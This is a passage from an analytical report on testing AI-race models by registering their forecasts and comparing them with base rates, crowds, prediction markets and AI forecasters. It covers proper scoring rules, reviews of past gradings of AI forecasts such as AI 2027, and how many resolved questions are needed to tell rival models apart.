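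Registrations are not completely immutable. Researchers can update their written answers after submission but not the files they submitted, according to the help page *Registration Files*, so the probabilities should go in a file. Researchers can also withdraw a registration or embargo it for up to four years, according to *Submit Your Draft Registration*. A long embargo would keep the forecasts from influencing developers, but would also let a modeller register several contradictory sets and reveal only the best one. OSF's guide *Preregistration* tells researchers to report the results of everything they specified in advance. Organisers can enforce this by publishing a list of all the entries at the start.

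OSF is also closing its projects, the workspaces where researchers have stored their code. According to the Center for Open Science's *OSF Project Changes*, researchers have been unable to create new projects since November 16, 2026, and existing projects become read-only after February 19, 2027. Registrations continue as before. A modeller can deposit the code in an archive such as Zenodo and link that exact version to the registration.

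Metaculus can supply forecasters as well as a timestamp, but the modeller gives up some control. Volunteer moderators review each proposed question, typically within a week or two, according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Metaculus then has sole discretion over how the question resolves. Its decision might differ from the contest judges' decision, so the modeller should state in the registration which one counts.

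A question may also attract few forecasters. A June 2026 listing on Metaculus' *Forecasting Platform* included one question with 123 forecasters and another with four. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) concerns CBRN-4, a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In mid-November 2025, almost five months after it opened, it had only three forecasters, whose combined estimate was October 2027. Anthropic has since changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), so someone may need to rule on which definition applies. A dedicated tournament might attract more people. Metaculus has run one on Chinese AI chips to support research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

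The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Outsiders can suggest questions through an online form, but the institute chooses and words them. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard coding problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, so experts can be a weak comparison on questions about capabilities. LEAP has also seldom repeated its questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth survey as the first to gather updates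 on an earlier one.

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to be accurate. They attract money to popular questions, such as Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, on which people had traded $319,365 by early November 2026. Even there, a bet on a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and a bet against it cost 37.3 cents. Because the two prices add up to more than a dollar, they implied a range of probabilities, from 62.7 to 68.3 percent. Organisers who use market prices should specify that they will use the midpoint and the minute at which they will record it.

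Prediction markets also reward insiders. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on these markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making $1.2 million on Polymarket by using internal data on what people had searched for (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). In September, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

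Insider trading can make a market price more accurate, but it makes the comparison with a race model less informative. A few employees may know weeks ahead that their company will revise its safety framework. If they trade on that knowledge, the race model will score worse than a price set partly by people who have seen the draft, which is weak evidence about the model's theory. An employee with influence over the decision could also bet on a change and then push for it.

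| | Timestamp | Control over wording | Participation | Reward for accuracy | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSF | Fixed for files | Full | Only those who register | None | Little to gain |
| Metaculus | Records forecasts, but users can revise them | Shared with moderators | From a handful to over a hundred | Track record, some prizes | Can take part, with less money at stake |
| LEAP | A survey period of about a month | Suggestions only | Selected panel | Recognition | Industry leaders may know their own company's plans |
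| Prediction market | Price changes constantly | Set by the market operator | Depends on public interest | Profit | Strong temptation |

A contest could register the race models on OSF and post the same questions, word for word, on Metaculus to get a crowd forecast. LEAP is better suited to supplying inputs for the models, such as the chance that a fifth developer joins.

### Why a crowd's forecast is not a model's forecast

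Using a crowd's forecasts of an AI race would be easier than modelling the race, but it wouldn't test the theory. Metaculus asks people for their own predictions and takes their track records into account when it combines them. Those people may have read about an AI race, or they may know that a company has just hired a new head of policy. Suppose a crowd gives a 15 percent chance that developer A will weaken its safety framework, and the race model gives 14.5 percent. If the crowd is right across many such questions, its forecasts deserve trust, but they don't support the model, because the crowd's members may have ignored the number of rivals.

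If a modeller finds the model's output implausible and enters a different number, the new forecast may well be better, but scoring it would test the modeller's judgement, as Green's studies tested the judgement of game theorists. Only a number that other people can reproduce from the registered code and inputs should count as the model's forecast. The modeller can register a personal forecast alongside it.

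### Four comparison forecasts

The base rate is the first hurdle for a race model, and organisers need to register the rule for calculating it as well as the result. A raw frequency gives zero for anything that has never happened, which is too confident. One standard correction adds one event and two periods to the record, so an event that occurred in *k* of *n* past periods gets

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

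Anthropic weakened a commitment in three of six half-years, so this still gives 50 percent. For an event that did not occur in any of six half-years, it gives 12.5 percent. If a question has no useful history, the organisers could use the share of forecasting questions in general that resolve as yes. That share is about 30 percent for yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, and Bosse and colleagues found 29 percent for their own set.

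A no-change forecast assumes that things stay as they are. It might give each possible change a 5 percent probability, to allow for surprises. Such a forecast would have done badly on whether Anthropic would revise its policy, because the company revises it often, but it might do very well on whether two governments will sign a treaty.

The third comparison is a human crowd. The organisers should set a minimum number of forecasters, for example 20, and say what happens if a question attracts fewer. They should also hide the race models' forecasts until the crowd has finished. Otherwise, the crowd may copy them, and the comparison will understate what the models add.

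The fourth is an AI forecaster, which is cheap to run on every question, including those that attract few human forecasters. The registration has to name the exact system, because small differences between systems can affect scores. Metaculus tested 65 bots with the same prompt in spring 2026, and one built on GPT-5.1 scored higher than one built on the newer GPT-5.2, although the gap could be due to chance. Elaborate systems by outside developers scored higher still, and none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten of the open tournament. The AI must also make its forecasts before the outcome is known, since a system asked later could find the answer online.

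### How good AI forecasters are

In 2026, Metaculus twice found no significant difference in accuracy between a team of leading AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Its FutureEval tournaments give both teams the same questions and hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The table below uses figures from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

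| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The teams may still differ even though the difference wasn't statistically significant. With 99 shared questions in the spring, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots did better than the professionals on numeric questions and slightly worse on the 63 yes-or-no questions, the type that a contest between race models would mostly use, but these samples are small. All the spring questions resolved by May, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

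The best individual professionals still forecast better than bots. They took the top four places in the summer when Wilson ranked people and bots together. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten, so an AI comparison should combine a few systems with good records rather than many systems. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, in August 2026.

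ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion but uses an older human comparison. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from their results. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

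Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this comparison is unfair. The company's superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024, with little chance to update, although discussion and updating are central to their method. Good Judgment also considers many of the questions too easy. One asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which takes far less judgement than a new geopolitical problem. The company sells superforecasting services and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection about old data is sound, and the institute lists the same limitation. That objection applies much less to Metaculus, which recruits professionals for each comparison.

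The most important objection for a contest between race models is that entrants can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market. That comparison is slightly harsh on the entrants, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, and they saw one from ten days earlier. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the market when Dominus tested each alone, but not after a correction for the 527 tests.

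Simple systems score much higher when they can see the market price. On an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, according to Dominus. Repeating the price would have scored about 71. An AI forecaster that copies the price is less useful as a separate comparison, because it may add nothing to the human crowd's forecast. The organisers could run the same system twice, once with access to crowd forecasts and once without. Many questions about safety frameworks will have no market, so good results on ForecastBench may not carry over to them.

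### Setting the forecasts side by side

*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows a practical way to lay out the comparison. It lists forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side, with the AI systems' reasoning. Resolved and annulled questions stay visible, so readers can see the complete record. For some questions, the page gives both the experts' median forecast and a version corrected for their past pessimism. A race modeller who adjusts a model's raw output could likewise publish both numbers.

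All the forecasts in a contest should have the same cut-off date. Bright Line Watch, however, discloses that its forecasts come from different dates. The AI company Mantic made its forecasts on June 16, the experts had until July 27, and the Metaculus figures are from August 11. The August forecasters had eight more weeks of news than Mantic, which could easily outweigh any difference in skill. The experts also answered only six of the questions, so any ranking that includes them should use just those six.

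The specimen entry below uses the worked example about developer A. Its other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | December 18, 2026, 12:00 UTC, on OSF; embargoed until December 31, 2026 |
| Question 14 | Will developer A weaken a commitment in its safety framework between January 1 and December 31, 2027? |
| Resolution | Coding rule and archived framework in the attached file; two judges, with a third if they disagree |
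| Model | Armstrong and colleagues, no-information version; code release 1.0, archived on Zenodo |
| Inputs | µ from 0.5 to 2; *e* from 0.5 to 1; 30 percent chance that a fifth developer joins by June 30, 2027 |
| Linking assumption | A fall in safety of at least 0.1 gives a 50 percent chance of weakening; other causes give 10 percent |
| Model's forecast | 14.5 percent (25 percent if a fifth developer joins, 10 percent if not) |
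| Alternative link, outside the main ranking | 23.5 percent, if a fall of at least 10 percent is enough |
| Base rate | 20 percent (no weakening in three years, so 1/5) |
| No change | 5 percent |
| Human crowd | Median on December 30, 2026, at 12:00 UTC, if at least 20 people have made forecasts |
| AI forecaster | Named system and prompt in the attached file; run at the same time, with and without access to crowd forecasts |
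| Main score | Average Brier score over all resolved questions |
| Stopping rule | Score the whole list on January 31, 2028, and publish no ranking before then |
| Annulment | Drop the question for every forecaster; no replacement |
| Changes | None; corrected models enter as new forecasts on open questions |

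## Scoring the forecasts when the events resolve

The specimen entry ranks forecasts by their average Brier score. The main alternative is the log score. If *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), the scores on a single question are:

- Brier score: (*p* − *x*)²
- Log score: −ln(*p*) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't

Lower Brier and log scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22 if the event happens, and 0.64 and 1.61 if it doesn't. Some fields write the formulas differently. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) doubles the Brier score and reverses the sign of both scores, so that higher is better, but this doesn't change any rankings.

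### Why both scores are proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of an event is *q* but states *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The stated probability affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The expected log score is −*q* ln(*p*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and its slope as *p* changes is

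(*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

The slope is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when it is above, so the score is again lowest at *p* = *q*. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 25 percent but states 10 percent raises their expected Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21 and their expected log score from 0.56 to 0.65.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If organisers scored the absolute difference between *p* and *x*, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.375 for stating 25 percent but only 0.25 for stating zero. This rule would reward modellers for rounding every forecast to 0 or 100 percent.

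### Five questions scored

The table shows the scores of a preemption model, a restraint model and a base rate on five questions. All the forecasts and outcomes are invented. The brackets give the Brier score and then the log score.

| Question | Happened? | Preemption model | Restraint model | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A weakens its safety framework | Yes | 80% (0.04, 0.22) | 60% (0.16, 0.51) | 50% (0.25, 0.69) |
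| Developer B weakens its safety framework | Yes | 70% (0.09, 0.36) | 50% (0.25, 0.69) | 40% (0.36, 0.92) |
| Three developers have published outside safety assessments | No | 10% (0.01, 0.11) | 30% (0.09, 0.36) | 30% (0.09, 0.36) |
| Two leading developers jointly halt training | Yes | 2% (0.96, 3.91) | 20% (0.64, 1.61) | 10% (0.81, 2.30) |
| The United States and China sign a treaty limiting AI | No | 5% (0.00, 0.05) | 15% (0.02, 0.16) | 10% (0.01, 0.11) |
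| Average | | 0.221, 0.930 | 0.233, 0.667 | 0.304, 0.875 |

The preemption model ranks first on the Brier score and last on the log score. Its forecasts were the best on four of the five questions, but it gave the joint halt only a 2 percent chance, and the halt happened. Under the log score, the penalty for that one forecast outweighs the model's advantage on the other four. Forecasting 50 percent on every question would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693, and only the restraint model beats both.

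Differences in log scores also translate into likelihood ratios. Over the five questions, the preemption model's total is higher than the restraint model's by about 1.32, and *e*^1.32 is about 3.7. If the questions are independent, this set of outcomes was about 3.7 times as probable under the restraint model as under the preemption model. Brier scores can't be interpreted this way. With only five questions, either ranking could easily be due to luck.

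### Zeros and rare events

The Brier score for a single forecast can't exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit. If the preemption model had given the joint halt a probability of 0 percent instead of 2 percent, its average Brier score would have risen from 0.221 to 0.229, still slightly better than the restraint model's. But its log score would have been infinite, however good its other forecasts were.

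Race models can easily produce probabilities of zero. In Tan's model, players deploy whenever the value of AGI exceeds a threshold, so a simulation will never show restraint if every draw is above the threshold. Such a zero may come from the parameter ranges rather than the theory. The modeller can avoid it by registering a minimum of, say, 1 percent, or by adding a background rate like the 10 percent in the worked example. A modeller who thinks the theory rules an event out can keep the zero and accept the penalty if the event happens.

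The two scores also treat rare events differently. Serafini and colleagues consider an event with a true probability of 0.1 percent, comparable to an estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. The Brier score depends on the absolute distance between the forecast and the true probability, so a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast above 0.2 percent. Under the log score, which depends on the relative distance, a forecast of zero scores worst. Similarly, if a treaty has a 2 percent chance, a model that forecasts 0 percent will on average get a better Brier score but a worse log score than one that forecasts 5 percent.

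Serafini and colleagues suggest choosing a score according to how the forecasts will be used. The log score may suit an alarm system, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit less dangerous settings. A joint halt or an attack on a data centre is closer to the alarm case, since a government that reads "0 percent" has no reason to prepare. Their main example compares two forecasts for 10,000 map cells. One gives each cell its true probability of 0.1 percent, and the other gives a third of that. The log score also identifies the true forecast slightly more often, 30 percent of the time compared with 21 percent for the Brier score. In almost all other cases, neither score can separate the two.

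The best argument for the Brier score is that it limits the penalty when judges make mistakes. If they wrongly resolve a question as yes, the error adds 4.6 to the log total of a model that gave the event a 1 percent chance, which is more than the restraint model's total for all five questions. Such errors are much more likely with safety policies than with earthquakes. A contest could reasonably publish both scores and rank the models by the one it registered.

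### Skill relative to a comparison forecast

A Brier score of 0.22 means little by itself, because some sets of questions are harder than others. A skill score compares it with the score of a comparison forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (model's average score / comparison's average score).

A Brier skill of zero means the model did no better than the comparison, and a negative value means it did worse. Against the base rate, the preemption model has a Brier skill of 27 percent and the restraint model 24 percent. Log scores are simpler to compare by subtraction. Per question, the restraint model scores 0.208 better than the base rate, and the preemption model scores 0.055 worse.

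Organisers should average the scores before taking the ratio. If they calculated a ratio for each question and averaged those, the rule would no longer be proper. For example, a forecaster who believed an event had a 10 percent chance, when the base rate was also 10 percent, would do best by stating about 0.1 percent. When the event doesn't happen, the base rate's score is so small that dividing by it magnifies the forecaster's own small error.

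Seismologists have used a score with a similar flaw. In some experiments by the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, evaluators ranked models by a "parimutuel gambling score", which rewards a forecaster for giving the actual outcome a higher probability than the average entrant did. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is proper only when two forecasts compete directly. With three or more, a forecaster can improve its expected score by moving its forecast away from the others' average. Suppose the true chance is 25 percent, and two models forecast 25 and 45 percent. A third model will then have a higher expected score than the accurate one if it forecasts anything between 5 and 25 percent. Ranking models by their gambling scores against a poor reference forecast can be worse still. In one of the paper's examples, it picks the wrong model 33 percent of the time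 and the right one almost never.

The paper also argues that average Brier scores can be compared between models that forecast different cells, because each score needs only a forecast and an outcome. Such comparisons are risky for race models. The preemption model's average would have been 0.036 instead of 0.221 if it had skipped the question about a joint halt, which is another reason to require an answer to every question.

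### Dates, quantities and conditions that never occur

Race models are often more informative about when something happens than about whether it happens by one deadline. A date forecast can be split into several yes-or-no forecasts, each with its own Brier score. In this example, two models forecast when developer A will first weaken its framework, which it does in August 2027.

| Weakened by | Outcome | Slow model | Fast model |
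|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | No | 10% (0.01) | 50% (0.25) |
| June 30 | No | 30% (0.09) | 70% (0.49) |
| September 30 | Yes | 50% (0.25) | 80% (0.04) |
| December 31 | Yes | 60% (0.16) | 90% (0.01) |
| Average | | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The slow model scores better overall, although the fast model would have scored much better than the slow one if the organisers had scored only the December deadline. The slow model's remaining 40 percent probability covers both "later" and "never", so the method also works for events that may not occur. The four rows still count as one question because a single event settles them all.

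The same approach works for quantities, such as the number of months between the leading developer and its closest rival. With very many thresholds, it becomes the continuous ranked probability score. If a modeller gives a single number, this score is the distance between that number and the outcome, so an unsure forecaster usually does better by spreading probability over a range of values.

Annulling a conditional question when its condition never occurs also keeps the scoring proper. In the worked example, the forecast was 25 percent if a fifth developer joined, and the chance of one joining was 30 percent. If the organisers counted the question as a no whenever nobody joined, a forecaster would do best by stating 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 percent, which is the probability that a fifth developer joins and the forecast event also happens. Annulment avoids this, provided the forecaster can't influence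 whether the condition occurs.

A forecast that depends on a broad condition can become impossible to score. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, announced that its forecasts of AI milestones would now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier supplementary material had implied an allowance for slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The new condition makes sense for a forecast about technology, but if a government slows development, nobody can score the forecasts. Even a company's decision to pause releases, like Anthropic's in November, could start an argument about whether the condition still holds. A race model can't use this condition because it is supposed to predict whether anyone slows down.

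### The grading of *AI 2027*

Nobody has scored race models this way yet, and the best-known gradings of AI forecasts don't use proper scores. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with many numbers and dates. Its own follow-up from February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimates that progress on the numerical predictions was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

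The results varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario's leading companies reached in June.

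The average depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent, while taking the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The individual figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The authors prefer the category averages because they don't consider computing power that central to the pace of AI progress. This is sensible, but they gave the reason alongside the results, and a critic could have given an equally sensible reason for preferring the higher figure.

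An error in the original forecast also created a choice about which version to score. The evaluation group METR measures AI's time horizon, meaning the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the originally shared graph, which contained the error. If the original forecast had been registered, the 0.66 would count, and the corrected version would be a separate entry.

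Pace doesn't measure accuracy. If one event arrives at 150 percent of the predicted pace and another at 50 percent, the average is 100 percent, although both forecasts were wrong. The authors use the figure to stretch or shrink the scenario's calendar, which is a reasonable use.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, with roughly 75 percent as the central figure. By then it had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks and the late-2025 computing figures, and it left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. The change from 65 to 75 percent doesn't by itself show that progress sped up, because the set of predictions also changed. Removing a bad miss on benchmarks would tend to raise the average, while removing computing predictions that were on schedule would tend to lower it.

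The prediction most relevant to race models was wrong. The scenario put its fictional leader, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025, but AI Futures Project now judges that the top American companies were within zero to two months of each other. The error could matter because, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead when capabilities are public. Shrinking the lead from six months to one would therefore remove five sixths of the leader's precautions. The error doesn't affect the 65 percent, because AI Futures Project discussed it in written comments and didn't include it among the 15 numbers. As a reader pointed out under the post, AI Futures Project also doesn't name the leading company or say how it measured the lead.

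The August review found that another prediction about behaviour had not come true. In the scenario's section on mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", the Chinese Communist Party consolidates the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority. The AI Futures Project wrote that it would probably have heard by then if this had happened. The scenario also put China roughly six months behind the best American models, and the review found this about right because a benchmark index put the gap at about seven months.

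Other people have graded the scenario, but their verdicts are hard to compare. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put reality about one month behind them. A one-month delay on something due three or four months after publication is a pace of 75 to 80 percent, so this verdict may not be much more favorable than the 65 percent grading. An unaffiliated tracker followed 53 predictions for about a year and counted 27 (51 percent) as confirmed, ahead or on track, though only 14 were confirmed. Nine weren't yet testable, and leaving those out would raise the share to 61 percent.

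FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had worked on the scenario's timelines, concedes that it is hard to measure how accurate a story is. It then lists parallels between the scenario and real events. In the scenario, the leading company sidelines or fires some "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on the use of its AI. FutureSearch fairly sees a similar political logic in the two events, but a judge with written rules would have to decide that the real event doesn't match the forecast, because the scenario was about individual employees and the real dispute was between a company and the government.

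The predictions in the AI 2027 scenario would have been much easier to assess if they had included probabilities. A snapshot of Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* shows a 9 percent chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalise AI research. If that doesn't happen by the deadline, the traders' Brier score will be 0.008. The scenario can't be given a Brier score because it includes the event without giving a probability for it.

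### The *State of AI Report* and "Situational Awareness"

The *State of AI Report* is an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the 69 forecasts in its record, made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. Publishing every miss is unusual and makes the record much more useful than a list of successes.

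The report argues that 48 percent is better than it sounds because most of its predictions are about unlikely events. That may be right, but nobody can check it without probabilities. If every prediction had been given a 70 percent chance, and partial hits counted as failures, the average Brier score would be 0.30, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. Giving each one 20 percent would score even worse, at 0.33, because far more than 20 percent of the events happened. Outsiders can't reliably judge the difficulty afterwards either. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), a review of that year's report, thought that its new predictions "mostly seem like matters of course", but only two of the ten were hits, while five were partial hits and three were misses.

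State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and some of the grades look generous. One forecast in the complete list, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), was that small image models would match the best accuracy at the time, 90.88 percent, with a tenth of the parameters. It counts as a hit, although the model in question reached 89.53 percent with about a fifth of the parameters. A forecast that regulators would investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 American election got half credit on the grounds that an investigation hadn't happened yet but still could. The report's policy is never to edit a prediction's wording, but the list notes that the 2024 edition broadened a forecast about a company acquiring a chip maker to include building one.

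On that list, 18 of the 69 forecasts are labelled as policy, geopolitics or safety, with seven hits, six partial hits and five misses. Few of them are close to what race models predict. A 2019 forecast that a major AI company would substantially change its governance was a miss, while a 2023 forecast that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments was a hit. A 2018 forecast, labelled as hardware, said that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. This didn't happen within the forecast's one-year deadline, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A race model could likewise be right about the direction of events but score poorly on timing.

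The June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027 and a government takeover of the leading AI projects. Two years later, Edison (2026) graded eight of the essay's predictions in a scorecard named after it, *Situational Awareness*. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source AI would fade and leave the United States with a lasting advantage. Edison graded it as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, but acknowledged that the narrower claim that the very best models would stay proprietary was still true.

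Edison also published conditions for changing the verdicts. For example, the verdict on the prediction about open-source AI would return to "open" if export controls or computing costs pushed open models more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. These conditions limit how freely Edison can revise the scorecard later, but Edison published them two years after the essay, when much of the evidence was already available. For the prediction of AGI by 2027, Edison had not yet defined the "meaningful fraction" of AI research that a system would have to automate, and asked readers for suggestions.

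The table compares the four gradings on the points that matter most for a contest between race models.

| Grading | Probabilities stated? | Rules fixed in advance? | Independent grader? | Share about actors' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, by its authors | No | Partly: numbers and dates, but apparently not how to average them | No | Small in the 65 percent figure, larger in the written comments |
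| *AI 2027*, by the outside tracker | No | No; the status levels came after the scenario | Yes, one person | Unclear, though it covers security and government |
| *State of AI Report* | No | Mostly: wording and deadline, but partial credit is a judgement | No | About a quarter, going by the labels |
| "Situational Awareness", by Edison | No | No | Yes, one person | At most three of eight |

A survey by the AI Digest came closer to a proper test, because participants forecast AI progress during 2025 on questions that the organisers had set beforehand. Epoch AI analysed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Participants overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88 percent when the actual figure was 81, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half. Benchmarks and revenue are easy to score, but they reveal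 little about whether competition makes developers less careful. Edison notes that scorecards have the same bias towards concrete, numerical claims over strategic ones that may matter more.

The evidence is mixed on whether forecasts of behaviour are less accurate than forecasts of technology. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), another review of the essay, finds that most of the predictions it examined about technology and infrastructure had come true or had support by May 2026, while most of the political ones had not. The leading labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and export controls had loosened instead of tightening, although some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. In July 2026, the State of AI Report put its own accuracy at 63 percent for research and 38 percent for geopolitics, but the second figure rests on only four forecasts. Its policy forecasts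 did slightly better than its research forecasts, at 67 percent. The outside tracker of *AI 2027* also found predictions about security and government running ahead of those about capabilities. None of these gradings adjusted for how hard the predictions were, so they can't settle whether behaviour is harder to forecast.

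## How many resolved predictions it takes to tell model families apart

In the five-question scoring example, the outcomes were 3.7 times as probable under the restraint model as under the preemption model. This is weak evidence, since a reader who had considered the preemption model four times as likely to be right would still slightly prefer it. A common, if somewhat arbitrary, standard is a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. If one of the two models is right and both seemed equally plausible at first, that ratio makes the favoured one about 95 percent likely to be right. The number of questions needed to reach it depends mostly on how much the models' forecasts differ.

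### The evidence in one question

Suppose one model gives an event a 70 percent chance and its rival gives it 40 percent. The event might be that a developer weakens a safety commitment soon after a close competitor has done so. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first model grows by a factor of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. If it doesn't happen, the ratio changes by a factor of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The factors from independent questions multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms:

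- The event happens: ln(1.75) = 0.560
- The event doesn't happen: ln(0.5) = −0.693

If the first model is right, the event happens 70 percent of the time, and the average gain per question is

0.7 × 0.560 − 0.3 × 0.693 = 0.184.

More generally, if the right model gives a probability of *p* and its rival gives *q*, the average gain is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is also the average difference between the two models' log scores. It is zero when the forecasts are the same and positive otherwise.

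A ratio of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln(20), or 3.00. If the 70 percent model is right, the average gain per question is 0.184, so reaching 3.00 takes about 16 questions. If the 40 percent model is right, the average gain is 0.192 and the number is again about 16. Forecasts of 90 and 20 percent require about 3 questions, while 55 and 45 percent require about 150. The gain is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between forecasts, so shrinking the gap from 30 points to 10 requires about nine times as many questions.

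A reader's initial doubts and errors in judging outcomes both raise these numbers. A reader who initially considered the rival four times as likely to be right needs a ratio of 80 to 1 to end up equally convinced, which takes about 24 questions instead of 16. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1 to 5 percent for an AI-based system that looked up the answers to forecasting questions. If 5 percent of resolutions are wrong, an event that happens 70 percent of the time will appear in the records 68 percent of the time. The average gain then falls from 0.184 to 0.159, and the contest needs about 19 questions instead of 16.

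### From 16 questions to 31

Sixteen questions is only the average needed. With 16 questions, the 70 percent model reaches a ratio of 20 to 1 only if at least 12 of the events happen, which has a 45 percent chance even when the model is exactly right. If only 11 happen, the ratio is about 15 to 1.

To plan for a better chance, organisers need to know how much the total varies. For a yes-or-no question, Serafini and colleagues give the variance of the score difference as *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)², where *a* is the difference when the event happens and *b* is the difference when it doesn't. In the example this is 0.21 × (0.560 + 0.693)², or 0.33, so the standard deviation is 0.574 per question. Over *n* independent questions, the total gain averages 0.184*n*, with a standard deviation of 0.574√*n*.

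After 31 questions, the average is 5.7 and the standard deviation is 3.2. The target of 3.0 is then 0.84 standard deviations below the average, and about four fifths of a normal distribution lies above that point. An exact count agrees. The right model needs at least 20 of the 31 events to happen, and the chance of that is 81 percent. (The exact chance moves up and down slightly as questions are added, because the number of events is always whole, so 31 is a round figure for planning.)

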